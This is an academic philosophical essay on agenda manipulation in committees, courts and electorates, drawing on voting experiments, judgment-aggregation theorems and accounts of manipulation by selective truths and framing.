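Palfrey reports that none of the 24 people who could have gained by voting strategically did so at the first meeting. Experience made a large difference. The five sessions with stable rankings included ten stretches in which a group kept the same rankings for at least two meetings, and in all ten the group reached the strategic result, whether or not people knew the others' rankings. When the rankings changed at every meeting, groups reached that result only if people knew the others' rankings, and some people never learned to vote strategically.

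These results give little reason to hope that disclosure will protect a committee. Eckel and Holt found that keeping the same preferences over successive meetings did more to encourage strategic voting than telling people how many voters were of each type. A legislature with stable factions may get that kind of practice, but a club that buys aircraft once in ten years doesn't. However, the experimenters disclosed only the voters' rankings. They didn't say that someone had chosen the agenda to get a particular result, or tell anyone how to prevent it. A frank announcement by a chair might do both.

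An earlier experiment, by Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson in 1988, made foresight easier by removing the need to guess how others would vote. Each committee had five voters, but four were computer programs that always voted sincerely. The one human participant knew this and knew the programs' rankings. Committees had four, six or eight options, and so held three, five or seven votes. In all three versions, sincere results were more common than strategic ones. Participants could practise without pay as often as they liked, and did so about five times on average, but those who practised more were no more likely to vote strategically. Palfrey suggests that telling people the programs voted sincerely may have encouraged them to do the same.

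Talking may work better than studying the rankings alone. Only one of the laboratory committees that Plott and Levine ran after their flying club vote could hold a straw poll about later stages, and it was the only one to avoid the result their model predicted. *Agendas and Strategic Voting* (Holt and Anderson, 1999) describes a classroom exercise in which students vote on public projects under several agendas, then work out through discussion how to design an agenda and how to vote against one. The exercise was meant for teaching, so it doesn't measure how many people learn.

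People can also guess at an undisclosed purpose. In a 1994 experiment by Arthur Lupia, voters could not see what the setter wanted or was proposing. But the setter had to pay money to make a proposal, so when one was made, voters could infer something about how much the setter stood to gain. Palfrey reports that the voters often drew the right conclusion.

Members who suspect the chair can punish the chair as well as vote strategically. In *Agenda Setting and Reciprocal Vote Trading*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) studied committees that voted on a series of separate bills. They point out that members who return favours may also punish a chair who manipulates the agenda. The threat of punishment gives a chair a reason to hide the purpose of the order even when members know the order.

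Controlling the order doesn't always give much advantage. In *Storable Votes and Agenda Order Control*, Casella (2008) gave each committee member one bonus vote to use on any of a series of yes-or-no proposals. Letting a chair choose the order made no difference to what people earned. Each proposal there passed or failed separately, whereas in the three-voter committee a vote for one option can eliminate another.

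### An insiders' game

Most people affected by a political agenda aren't on the committee. Sabl calls it "heresthetic overload" when politicians overwhelm these outsiders with procedural detail. Noggle explains that a team releases, or encourages the release of, "colossal amounts of information" and then offers a simple but biased account of what it means. Sabl thinks this is easier to do with procedure than with policy, because procedure is so complicated and obscure. Palfrey mentions that the 2011 edition of *Robert's Rules of Order*, a standard American manual for running meetings, has more than 800 dense pages, and the *Dummies* guide to it has 360.

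Dowding and Oprea partly answer this. Testimonial honesty requires relevant information, and they warn that too much information can lead people to worse decisions than a little of the right kind. Someone who publishes thousands of pages to hide one motive therefore doesn't meet that requirement. The council chair's announcement took four sentences, and a legislative leader could write one just as short.

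But outsiders would still have to check whether the leader's four sentences were true, which would require knowing the rules and roughly how everyone was going to vote. Sabl doubts that this is worth their time and concludes that "knowledge of political maneuvering is inherently an insiders' game". Suppose a bill would cost you 1,000 pounds, and there is a one in 100,000 chance that your understanding the procedure would change whether it passed. Your effort would then be worth a penny to you on average, so you could sensibly spend your time on something else.

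The argument is much weaker for the council of nine, where one opponent can stop the sale by changing a flight and tying the vote. It is also weaker when some insiders are on the losing side, because they have good reason to study the procedure and tell the public about it. Journalists may do the same. Outsiders would then have to decide whom to believe, and the losing side will have its own version of events.

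## The view that the group itself is what gets manipulated

If no member of the three-voter committee is a victim, and the chair hides nothing, the only possible victim is the committee itself. Some philosophers defend the view that groups can be victims by looking at campaigns that target whole electorates. The view also draws support from the theory that organised groups such as courts and companies are agents with their own judgments, which someone could tamper with.

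### Careless influence on a population

The account of electorates borrows from the philosopher Michael Klenk, who thinks manipulators are guilty of a kind of negligence. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk describes a manipulator as someone who chooses a means of influence because it works, not because it shows other people what reasons they have. He originally called this fault carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because "carelessness" made readers think of someone lazy. Iago, for example, planned carefully but didn't care whether Othello had any real reason to be jealous.

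Pham, Rubel and Castro (2022), in *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, adapt this account to groups. On their definition, someone aims to manipulate a group when:

1. they use some tactic to try to get the group to do something, and
2. they disregard whether the tactic reveals any reasons the group may have for doing it.

They call the manipulation emergent if it has three further features. It is holistic, meaning it can't be reduced to the manipulation of individuals. It is multiply realisable, meaning it doesn't depend on which particular individuals respond. And it works through powers or regularities that exist only at the group level, such as the mobilisation of a social movement.

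Their main example is the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago. Of the two main parties, Indo-Caribbean voters tend to support the United National Congress and Afro-Caribbean voters tend to support the People's National Movement. Neither ethnic group is a majority. A pensioner named Percy Villafana had crossed his arms and refused to let the prime minister walk across his property, and his gesture became the emblem of a protest movement called "Do So". Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm working for the United National Congress, promoted the movement with graffiti that seemed to come from young people. Alexander Nix, later the firm's chief executive, explained in a sales presentation that the campaign would encourage all young people not to vote, but that young Indo-Caribbeans would vote anyway because their parents told them to.

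Nix told potential clients that this produced a difference of about 40 per cent in turnout among people aged 18 to 35 and swung the election by about 6 per cent. These are the firm's own sales claims, and Nix was known for exaggerating. He later denied that the firm had ever suppressed votes and said the campaign was a protest against corruption. Pham and colleagues accept that it is unclear whether such campaigns work at all.

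An invented election shows how the plan was supposed to work. Party X has 510 supporters and party Y has 490. Posters urge young people not to vote, and 25 of X's 200 young supporters stay home. Y's young supporters see the same posters but vote as usual, so Y wins by 490 to 485. Whoever put up the posters didn't need to know which of X's supporters would stay home, because any 21 of the 200 would have been enough. The posters may have had only a slight effect on each person who did. The plan relied on a difference between two sections of the population, and nobody could find that difference by studying one voter.

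Pham and colleagues call this stochastic manipulation. The manipulator reaches many people, assuming that only a few will change their behaviour and that those few will be enough. The researchers also describe fragmented manipulation, in which a central group spreads its message through people whom the audience already trusts and makes it look like part of a genuine movement. "Do So" was an example of both, and they argue that the Internet Research Agency's work was too. The agency, a Russian state-supported organisation, ran networks of fake American social media accounts before the 2016 presidential election. Its content reached 126 million people on Facebook, and Pham and colleagues find it implausible that merely seeing it took away all those people's ability to think for themselves.

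Pham and colleagues are mainly worried about legitimacy. A government may be legitimate because it settles fairly between citizens who want different things, or because its decisions respond to well-supported beliefs about what should be done. They argue that both kinds of legitimacy depend on citizens trusting each other and institutions such as the press. They imagine an assembly whose members all want to build, say, a clinic and would all contribute to it. Rumours about free-riders make each member doubt that the others will contribute, so it is reasonable for each to vote no, and the assembly rejects a project that all its members want.

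### Does anything happen to the group alone?

"Do So" was probably not holistic. If the campaign worked, some young people didn't vote because of graffiti whose origin the firm had disguised. The graffiti influenced those people, if only slightly, and nobody at the firm seems to have cared whether they had good reason not to vote. On Klenk's original account, the firm was probably trying to manipulate each of them. Pham and colleagues reply that the damage to the election doesn't depend on whether anyone was individually manipulated. That may be true, but it shows only that the harm was collective. The firm could still have manipulated the group by influencing many individuals slightly.

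The chair of the three-voter committee fits the definition better. The chair uses the order of votes to get the committee to choose A, and doesn't care whether that order brings out any reason to choose A. No member changes their mind, and the plan would work just as well if the members swapped rankings. The plan exploits a majority cycle, which exists only in the group, since each member's own ranking is consistent.

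But the definition seems to include too much. Suppose voter 3 wants the committee to choose C and votes for C to bring that about, without trying to reveal reasons to anyone. This meets both basic conditions, yet nobody would call it manipulation. The obvious reply is that the committee asked for voter 3's vote. That seems right, but it depends on knowing what belongs to the committee's own way of deciding, which the two conditions don't specify.

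The argument about legitimacy is also harder to apply to the chair. Pham and colleagues think emergent manipulation matters morally because it is meant to increase mistrust. The chair's plan doesn't need mistrust, and may even work better if the members trust the chair.

### Three judges and one verdict

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents because they form judgments about the world, have goals and act on both. Such a group consists entirely of people and the rules that organise them, but we can assess its judgments and actions as those of one agent.

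Their argument builds on a puzzle about courts, which Grossi and Pigozzi (2012), in *Introduction to Judgment Aggregation*, trace to the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law says that the defendant is liable if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant broke it (Q), and not otherwise. Suppose the judges believe the following:

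| | P: valid contract | Q: breach | P and Q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge's views are consistent, majorities hold that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it and that the defendant isn't liable. The court can't rule all three. If the judges vote on whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it, and let the verdict follow, the defendant loses. If they vote only on the verdict, the defendant wins. Whoever decides which propositions the judges vote on therefore decides the verdict, even if every judge votes sincerely.

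Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. As Moen (2021) explains in *Eliminating Group Agency*, List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure meeting certain conditions can always produce complete and consistent group judgments on connected propositions like these. The conditions are that the procedure accepts any consistent judgments the members hold, gives every member equal weight, and decides every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition.

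A group, then, sometimes has to adopt a judgment that most or even all of its members reject in order to keep its judgments consistent. Suppose a conclusion requires three premises, and each of three members accepts a different two of them. Every premise passes by two votes to one, so the group is committed to a conclusion that none of its members believes. List and Pettit think we can't explain such judgments by looking only at what the members believe. They conclude that groups with procedures for handling these conflicts have a "surprising degree of autonomy".

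The three-voter committee has a similar structure if we treat its members' rankings as judgments about which option is better. When the chair puts B against C and then the winner against A, the committee votes that B is better than C and that A is better than B. Together, these judgments imply that A is better than C. Two of the three members think C is better than A, but the chair never holds a vote between those two options.

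### Which answers an agenda setter can reverse

In *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, Dietrich (2016) asks whether any voting rule could prevent this. He begins with a central bank whose chair wants its board to conclude that prices will rise, although only one of the three members thinks so. The chair takes that question off the agenda and instead asks whether the economy will grow, and whether growth would mean inflation. A different majority says yes to each question, and the two answers together imply that prices will rise.

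Dietrich defines three kinds of protection against such a chair:

- **Basic:** the chair can't change the group's answer to a question on the agenda by adding or removing other questions.
- **Full:** the chair also can't change any answer that merely follows from the group's votes.
- **Focal:** the chair can't change any answer, whether direct or implied, that every member agrees with.

If an agenda contains more than one real issue, the only rules that fully protect a group against agenda manipulation are those that let one member decide everything and those that give the same result however people vote. Suppose three judges think that damages should be 5,000, 15,000 and 25,000 pounds respectively. They agree by two votes to one that the damages should be at least 10,000 pounds, and by the same margin that they should be less than 20,000. Together these votes imply a figure between 10,000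 and 20,000, but if the judges are asked directly whether the figure lies in that range, only one says yes.

Basic protection is sometimes possible. The court in the contract case could adopt a rule of accepting a proposition only if all three judges accept it. It would then reject P, Q and "P and Q", and leaving out some of those questions wouldn't change its answers to the rest. List and Pettit's theorem doesn't apply to this rule because the rule treats acceptance and rejection differently, requiring three votes to accept a proposition but only one to reject it.

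But all three judges agree that at least one of P and Q is true. By rejecting both, the court implicitly denies something that every judge believes, and a chair who asked them about it directly would get a unanimous yes. The rule therefore doesn't provide focal protection. Dietrich proves that, for almost every agenda, any rule that gives both basic and focal protection, and adopts the members' judgments when they agree about everything, makes one member a dictator.

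The exceptions are agendas with at most two issues and agendas whose questions form a scale, such as whether damages should be at least 10,000, at least 20,000 or at least 30,000 pounds. On a scale, majority voting gives both kinds of protection. But when a group ranks three or more options, even basic protection requires a dictator, again assuming that the rule follows the members when they agree completely.

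These theorems assume that members' judgments stay the same whatever the agenda, so they don't cover chairs who persuade people. They also concern what a chair could do, and Dietrich leaves open whether a chair would do it. If almost every group without a dictator can be influenced this way, we can't say that someone has manipulated a group just because a different agenda would have led it to a different decision.

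### Can anyone bypass a group's reasoning?

Raz describes manipulation as interference with how someone reaches decisions, and this account could cover groups as well as people. Collins and de Haan (2023) apply it directly to organisations in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*.

In one of Collins and de Haan's cases, a company has put its workers' safety first for many years. It then goes into involuntary administration, and the administrator makes its production committee vote only on premises: whether to cut safety engineers' hours, whether to delay maintenance and whether to increase output. Any two of these changes would be safe together, but all three would not. Each passes with a majority, although no member supports all three, and several workers die in an accident. Collins and de Haan think that the company was manipulated, and their view doesn't require that the administrator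 manipulated any member of the committee.

Replacing a group's decision procedure plausibly interferes with its reasoning. The closest equivalent for a person might be an operation that changed how they drew conclusions. But this administrator had seen the new procedure work well elsewhere and may not have foreseen the result. Klenk would probably not call the administrator a manipulator, because he focuses on what the influencer cared about, whereas Collins and de Haan focus on the effect on the company's capacity to decide.

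The difference between these tests matters for the three judges. One presiding judge might always make the court vote on P and Q because the parties deserve to know the reasons for a verdict. Another might do so only in this case, after working out that it will make the defendant lose. The verdict is the same, but only the second judge is indifferent to whether the agenda helps the court respond to reasons.

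The agenda's origin also matters. If the court's rules require it to vote on premises, the agenda is part of how the court reasons. If the second judge freely chose the agenda after predicting the votes, it looks more like something done to the court. An imposed procedure can also become a group's own. Collins and de Haan hold the company responsible for the deaths, even though the administrator imposed the procedure, because the company could have protected its commitment to safety in its constitution and still had to decide how to act under the new procedure. They wouldn't hold a professor responsible in the same way if her dean had secretly hired brainwashers to change her values, because nobody expects professors to guard against that.

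Having authority to act for a group doesn't make every use of that authority the group's own act. A treasurer who is allowed to sign a club's cheques still steals from the club if he writes one to himself. So the fact that a group's rules let the chair choose the agenda doesn't by itself show that the group chose the order, in the way a person decides what to think about first.

A chair can bypass a group's reasoning in one fairly exact sense. Pettit favours procedures in which members notice conflicts between their majority judgments and discuss how to resolve them. The three judges could hold a trial vote on P, Q and liability, see that the results conflict, and argue about which one to give up. Similarly, if a barrister leads you to accept P and then Q, you may notice that you don't believe both and take one back. A presiding judge who keeps liability off the agenda makes the court less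 likely to notice and resolve its conflict, even though each judge's own reasoning is unaffected.

In the three-voter committee, the chair does the same thing by leaving out the vote between A and C. The comparison with a person is less helpful here, because holding that vote would reveal the cycle but not how to resolve it.

### Members who vote strategically

In *Groups as fictional agents*, Lars Moen (2023) thinks there is no group mind to manipulate. He relies on a principle that List and Pettit also accept, that we should attribute no more mental life to something than we need to explain its behaviour. List and Pettit say that the members' judgments alone can't explain the group's. Moen agrees, but thinks we can explain the group's judgments if we also consider what the members want and who controls the agenda. If the court finds the defendant liable, we can explain the verdict by the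 fact that someone chose to put P and Q to a vote, without supposing that the court itself reasoned from P and Q.

Members can also misreport their judgments. Suppose judges 2 and 3 care only about the verdict, and the court votes on P and Q. Judge 2 can vote against P despite believing it, and the defendant will win, as in a direct vote on liability. Moen argues that if the judges instead care mainly about the premises they accept, they will vote for liability even when the court votes directly on the verdict. He concludes that the outcome depends on the members' aims and not on the procedure.

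Strategic voting can also leave a group with beliefs that none of its members holds. In Moen's example, three members of a political party vote on whether greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming, whether cutting them would avoid harming the economy, and whether it would avoid an intolerable loss of liberty. If the answer to all three is yes, the party has to support cuts. All three members believe that emissions cause warming, but two of them oppose the cuts and vote no on every premise, so the party officially denies something that everyone in it believes. List and Pettit require an agent to form mostly true beliefs from the evidence it has, and Moen thinks that strategic voting makes groups unreliable at this.

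Moen (2024) argues in *Collective Agency and Positive Political Theory* that political scientists who treat legislatures and parties as agents will fail to appreciate how much depends on agenda control and strategic voting.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks the chair manipulates the group, because Moen would treat the chair's control over the result as evidence that there was no group agent. But when Iago deceives Othello, nobody concludes that Othello has no mind. Moen could answer that we have plenty of other evidence that Othello has one, and that someone almost always has the opportunity to control a group. However, people can almost always be deceived too. If a court has followed the same rules for decades, and its judges mostly vote sincerely, the fact that a presiding judge could sometimes rig the agenda doesn't seem enough to show that the court isn't an agent.

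Moen's claim that the procedure makes no difference also depends on what each member cares about. Suppose judge 2 cares only about the verdict, while judge 3 cares most that the court accept Q. If the court votes on P and Q, judge 2 votes against P, and the defendant wins. If it votes only on liability, judge 3 votes yes because a finding of liability commits the court to Q, and the defendant loses by two votes to one. The agenda still decides the verdict, but each agenda now gives the opposite result from before.

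But when both judges care only about the verdict, strategic voting takes away the presiding judge's power. Moen notes that it can weaken an agenda setter in this way. So the more reason we have to think that members vote strategically to get the verdict they want, the less we need to worry that someone is using this kind of agenda against them.

List and Pettit suggest that groups could encourage sincere voting by creating a culture in which members approve of honesty. Moen doubts that this would work, because members would have to know each other's real views, want each other's approval, and disapprove of strategic votes even when they liked the result. His doubts seem reasonable for political parties but may be less serious for judges, who often have to publish reasons that their colleagues will read and remember. If a court's judges vote sincerely, the court has a better claim to be a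 group agent, but a presiding judge can also rig its agenda more easily.

### Who has a complaint?

Even if some groups are agents, an electorate probably isn't. Moen reports that Pettit himself accepts that we may be speaking metaphorically when we call an electorate an agent. Collins and de Haan restrict their argument to highly organised groups. An electorate has no procedure for keeping its judgments consistent, and the young voters of Trinidad and Tobago didn't even form a separate electorate. List and Pettit's theory therefore gives little support to the "Do So" example. The second condition for emergent manipulation also requires us to say what reasons a group has, which is hard if the group isn't an agent.

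Pham and colleagues allow for a more modest interpretation, on which a group of citizens may not "really have any moral status", but the citizens' collective interests sometimes require us to treat it as if it did. Manipulating an electorate would then be a little like manipulating a share price, where someone interferes with the price but the investors who relied on it have the complaint.

Organised groups raise a similar problem, because a court can be an agent without having feelings or a life that could go badly. List and Pettit believe group agents are real, but they also want to keep a special moral place for individual humans. Rovane (2014) calls this combination unstable, which gives them reason to say more about what we owe to groups. Lampert (2021) discusses a bolder view, defended by the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum, that a state can rule free people legitimately only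 if it is itself a free moral agent. If Applbaum is right, manipulating a state might threaten its right to rule, but Lampert rejects his argument.

I think a better reply is that the members share a claim to make the decision. If two people own a house together and someone sells it without asking them, both can complain, even if one of them had wanted to sell. Their complaint doesn't require that anything besides the two of them was wronged. Suppose the members of the three-voter committee hire a consultant to run their meeting, and the consultant arranges the votes so that A wins. Voter 1 is pleased with A, but can still join the others in complaining that the consultant made a decision that belonged to the three of them. They can all make this complaint even though none of them had more influence than the others.

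Klenk's account leaves room for this reply because he distinguishes manipulating from being manipulated. On his view, behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. In his main examples, the injustice is done to the person whose behaviour it explains, but his definition doesn't explicitly require that. One could therefore extend it to say that the committee's choice of A was manipulated because an injustice to its members explains it, even if the committee itself can't suffer an injustice.

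The members still have to show that the consultant had no right to choose the order. This is easy if they asked for a neutral meeting, but not if they let the consultant use any order for any reason. They also have to explain what it means for the decision to be theirs when the majorities form a cycle, since no option was bound to win without the consultant's help.

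## Whether choosing what gets discussed leaves reasoning intact

If a consultant arranges the votes of the three-voter committee so that A wins, the members can complain that they lost control of the decision, but not that the consultant interfered with their thinking. Someone who chooses what a group discusses has a weaker defence against that second complaint. The secretary of the housing co-operative defeated the heat pump by bringing up its noise and not mentioning the air, and this affected what members had in mind when they voted.

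Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares changing a person's circumstances to herding cattle, and manipulating the person to riding a horse. Setting the order of votes is like herding, because it limits which outcomes the group can reach but leaves members to decide how to vote. Choosing the issues seems closer to riding, though whether it damages anyone's reasoning depends on what good reasoning requires.

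### What people should attend to

In Noggle's account, a manipulator tries to make people fall short of certain ideals. One of these ideals is that a person attends to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to the situation.

One way to violate this standard is to draw attention to something irrelevant. Suppose Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried about redundancies at work, and Jack reminds her of them to make her anxious and so easier to bully. Noggle counts this as manipulation because the redundancies, though a real possibility, have nothing to do with the holidays. He quotes the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who says emotions direct attention much as a committee chairman does, since "questions have much to do with the determination of answers".

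Leaving out something relevant also violates the standard. Noggle's example is a charity that collects for a good cause but doesn't mention that it spends a very high percentage of the money on overheads, including large salaries for its administrators and fund-raisers. The donors may hear nothing false, but the charity keeps their attention away from a fact that matters to their decision.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* describes the same standard as a matter of degree. Someone falls short of it by giving too much attention to something less relevant to the choice. This fits member 4 of the co-operative, who has asthma and cared twice as much about air as about cost, but voted on cost alone.

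It doesn't follow that the secretary manipulated member 4. As Noggle admits, there is no procedure for determining what is relevant to a decision, and reasonable people disagree about it. He considers judging relevance by an objective standard, by the view of the person being influenced or by the view of the influencer, and chooses the last. One of his reasons is that manipulation then works like lying. You are lying if you assert something you believe is false, even if it turns out to be true, and you are manipulating people if you try to lead them away from what you think they should attend to, even if you are wrong.

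On this account, the secretary acted manipulatively if they knew about the asthma and kept quiet because of it, but not if they honestly thought the effect on the air was too small to mention. In both cases, member 4 would have known just as little and voted the same way. The distinction makes sense for deciding whether to blame the secretary, but we can't use it to judge whether member 4's reasoning was intact, because that doesn't depend on what the secretary was thinking.

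### Three standards for intact reasoning

People who say that a tactic left everyone's reasoning intact could mean any of three things:

- **Truth:** the person believes nothing false about the choice.
- **Validity:** the person's choice follows from what they have heard and what they care about.
- **Full view:** the person makes the choice they would make with all the relevant considerations in mind.

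Member 4 easily meets the validity standard, because someone who has heard only about cost and noise, and who dislikes the cost but doesn't mind the noise, should vote no.

The truth standard is harder to apply. Member 4 believes nothing false about the pump. But if the secretary opens the meeting by saying "these are the issues we need to consider", member 4 may falsely conclude that nothing else important is at stake. If the secretary says "there are two things I'd like to raise", member 4 has less reason to draw that conclusion. A selection of true statements can therefore fail the truth standard if the speaker implies that it is complete.

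Member 4 fails the full-view standard, which is probably the one people have in mind when they complain that they would have voted differently if they had known. But the standard is very demanding, since hardly anyone votes with every relevant consideration in mind. Member 4 would fail it just as badly if nobody in the building had known that replacing the boiler would improve the air.

A more practical question is how member 4 would have voted after hearing everything the secretary knew and expected to matter to member 4. Answering it doesn't require a complete list of issues, and it identifies the failures the secretary could have prevented.

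### Persuading with selected truths

Breakey (2023) argues in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* that people can manipulate a listener while saying only true things in support of a conclusion they sincerely believe. In the main example, Anna wants to persuade Bob of her strongly pro-choice view of abortion. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against that view. She thinks he would be wrong to do that, so she avoids mentioning them. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation", provided Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to withhold such facts.

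The argument starts from Bob's agreement to a discussion, in which he would naturally want to make up his mind using all the evidence he considers relevant. Anna's case is persuasive partly because it seems complete. By hiding the facts, she replaces his judgement about what they mean with her own, and loses the chance to find out if she is mistaken. Her method also depends on Bob not knowing about it, so it fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test". Even if Anna is right about abortion, Bob may abandon his new belief when he comes across the missing facts.

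On Noggle's account, Anna doesn't seem to be manipulating Bob, because she is keeping his attention on what she believes is relevant, not trying to mislead him. One could still criticise her for not respecting his judgement. Breakey's view suits group decisions better, because the members are meant to judge for themselves what matters. If the secretary thinks member 4 makes too much of the asthma, the secretary can say so at the meeting and let member 4 answer.

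One objection is that every speaker has to choose what to say. *The Ethics of Manipulation* points out that even a nutrition label, which contains only information, might lead shoppers to choose food for health instead of taste. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) also treat framing, the choice of what to stress and how to put it, as an unavoidable part of communication.

Breakey accepts much of this. Speakers can put their best points first and spend most of their time on them. They can leave out the objections if they have only a few minutes, and someone writing for a wide audience can't deal with every reader's concerns. But lack of time is a poor excuse in a long discussion, and hiding evidence in the small print still counts as suppressing it. The secretary could have covered the air in one sentence, so lack of time doesn't excuse leaving it out.

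Another objection is that listeners can ask for more. Breakey replies that a listener "doesn't know what he doesn't know", and that we don't excuse liars just because their victims could have looked up the truth. Member 4 could ask whether there was anything else to consider, and a secretary who said no would be lying. But most people don't ask, and member 4 has no particular reason to ask about the air.

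The objection is more convincing when listeners already know the missing fact, since they can raise it themselves, or when they know they are hearing only one side. Jurors, for example, know that the rules of evidence keep some information from them, and customers don't expect a salesperson to list a product's faults.

The same silence can therefore be manipulative from one person and acceptable from another. Everyone knows member 5 is against the pump, so the others can expect a speech about noise from member 5 to be one-sided. They will probably expect more from a secretary whose job is to list the issues. A secretary who is also a known opponent is harder to judge. In a similar example from Breakey, you buy a car from a close friend who sells them, and you may expect frank advice while your friend is giving you a sales pitch.

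### What emphasis does to people's opinions

Researchers have tested how much emphasis matters by presenting the same issue to different people in different ways. Druckman (2001) notes that opinions about a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether a speaker frames it as a question of free speech or of public safety. Both descriptions could be accurate.

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined the results of 138 experiments on political framing. Framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were also small in more realistic studies where people encountered competing frames.

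By a common convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation. If a frame had an effect of that size, about 69 per cent of the people who saw it would be above the average of a comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if the frame did nothing. For a small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation, the figure is about 58 per cent.

It is unclear which of these results best fits a meeting. A show of hands is behaviour, but raising your hand straight after a discussion also resembles stating an opinion. Even a small effect could matter if the vote is close. In a group of 101 people who would otherwise divide 52 to 49, two people changing sides would reverse the result.

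The secretary also did more than change the emphasis, because member 2 hadn't been thinking about the noise at all. In a 2015 working paper that Amsalem and Zoizner cite, Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus concluded that information changes people's opinions more than emphasis does. If so, hiding a fact that members don't know should affect them more than playing down one they already know.

The results on competing frames suggest that a group can protect itself by letting both sides raise issues. In the co-operative, a supporter of the pump could have brought up the air if they had known about it, but the secretary may have been the only person who did.

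Discussion helps too, but only if people bring different information to it. In a 2003 experiment, James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson gave people an article that presented campaign finance reform either as a question of free speech or as a way to limit special interests. Some of them then discussed it in small groups. The effect of the framing disappeared in groups whose members had read different articles, but not in groups where everyone had read the same one. A meeting that works from a single list of issues is more like the second kind of group, so discussion may not make up for what the list left out.

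*A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012) gives another reason to doubt that listeners will look for what is missing. In most framing experiments, people see only what the researchers give them. This study followed opinions about health care policy over time and let participants choose information for themselves. They kept the opinions they had formed from the first frame and rejected later frames, much as if they had heard the first one several times. Druckman and colleagues suggest that opinions may often stay the same because people look for information in a biased way.

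If this also happens in groups that deliberate, whoever writes the briefing papers has an advantage. Members usually read the briefing first, and although they are free to look elsewhere, they may do so mainly to confirm what they read in it. However, the experiment was about individual opinions, and members of a citizens' jury have to defend their views to each other, which could make them look further.

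People who respond to a frame may still be reasoning well. Druckman reviewed the earlier evidence and found some isolated cases of incompetence, but concluded that people generally use frames "in a competent and well-reasoned manner". Flusberg and colleagues similarly see many framing effects as sensible responses to different information. Someone who becomes more tolerant of a rally after hearing about free speech is responding to a consideration that matters.

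That supports the claim that framing usually leaves reasoning valid, but it doesn't show that people meet the full-view standard. To test that, researchers would have to compare people who heard only some of the relevant considerations with people who heard them all. Experiments with competing frames come closest. Framing has less effect in those experiments, so some people who heard only one side would probably have reached a different view if they had heard both.

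### Two mistakes that cancelled out

The full-view standard also shows something odd about the heat pump vote. Members 1 and 3 support the pump and member 5 opposes it whatever the group discusses, so the result depends on members 2 and 4:

| Issues discussed | Member 2 | Member 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Yes | No | Passes 3–2 |
| Cost and noise | No | No | Fails 2–3 |
| Cost, noise and air quality | No | Yes | Passes 3–2 |

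When the group had discussed only cost, members 2 and 4 were each going to vote differently than they would have if they had considered all three issues. Their mistakes cancelled out, so the pump was going to pass, as it would have after a full discussion. The secretary then corrected only member 2's mistake, and the pump failed.

This makes it hard to say whom the secretary manipulated. Member 2 learned something true and relevant, and made the choice a full discussion would have led to. Member 4 was no worse informed than before the secretary spoke. Noggle says that, strictly speaking, a manipulator tries to make people fall further short of the ideals than they already do. The secretary didn't try to do this to either member.

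But Noggle also counts the charity's silence as manipulation, and its donors may have known nothing about the overheads beforehand either. One difference is that the charity was asking its donors to do something, while the secretary only needed member 4 to keep opposing the pump. Breakey allows that persuaders can manipulate people to keep them believing what they already believe. That could cover member 4 if the secretary was trying to maintain member 4's opposition. If the secretary was thinking only about member 2, it is more natural to say that the secretary failed to help member 4. That failure is more serious if the secretary's job was to keep everyone informed.

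The example also points to a limit on what someone can achieve by choosing the issues. When a group votes once on a single proposal, that person can change the result only if at least one member votes differently from how they would after a full discussion.

A chair who controls the order of votes doesn't need anyone to fall short in this way. The chair of the three-voter committee can choose the winner even when the members all know each other's rankings and look ahead, so the chair's power doesn't depend on sincere voting, which one could count as falling short because it ignores the later vote. The presiding judge who decides whether the court votes on the premises or on the verdict also doesn't need the judges to lack any knowledge, provided that they vote sincerely.

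| Case | Truth | Validity | Full view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chair orders the votes, and all three voters know the rankings and look ahead | Met | Met | Met |
| The secretary raises noise, omits air and doesn't suggest that the list is complete | Met | Met | Member 4 fails |
| The secretary says that the list is complete | Member 4 fails | Met | Member 4 fails |
| Nobody at the meeting knows about the air | Met | Met | Member 4 fails, but nobody hid anything |
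| Jack's reminder makes Jill too anxious to refuse | Met | Jill fails | Jill fails |

Raising an overlooked issue can also give a group a fuller view of a decision. Magnuson's constitutional argument may have done this, if it was sound and the senators had already heard the case for moving the gas.

Whether the secretary's selection is a real test of group manipulation therefore depends on the standard for intact reasoning. If the standard requires only truth and validity, the secretary changed the result while leaving everyone's reasoning intact, as long as nobody thought the list was complete. Someone who requires a full view can reply that member 4's reasoning was flawed and the secretary exploited the flaw. Answering this objection requires a case like the fully informed committee, where the chair can still choose the winner although every member has considered everything.

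## Whether there was a group decision to divert

When every member of the three-voter committee has considered everything, nobody can trace the result to a gap in someone's thinking. But to say that the chair diverted the committee, we need a baseline, which is the result the committee would have reached if nobody had steered it. Riker denied that there is one, because every way of deciding favours some option. How far he was right depends on how the members rank the options and which options they get to vote on.

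### With a best option and without one

The committee's preferences form a cycle, so for every option that could have won, there was another that two of the three members preferred. Riker's defence therefore works here, at least against the charge that the chair defeated what the group wanted.

Riker's argument doesn't work for the school board that offered its voters a budget of 79 or a fallback of 20. The board got 79 by keeping 50, the Condorcet winner, off the ballot. All five voters prefer 70 to 79, so no voting method that respects unanimous preferences would choose 79 if 70 were also on the ballot. This is true even if, as Riker could repeat, the Condorcet winner is only what one method picks.

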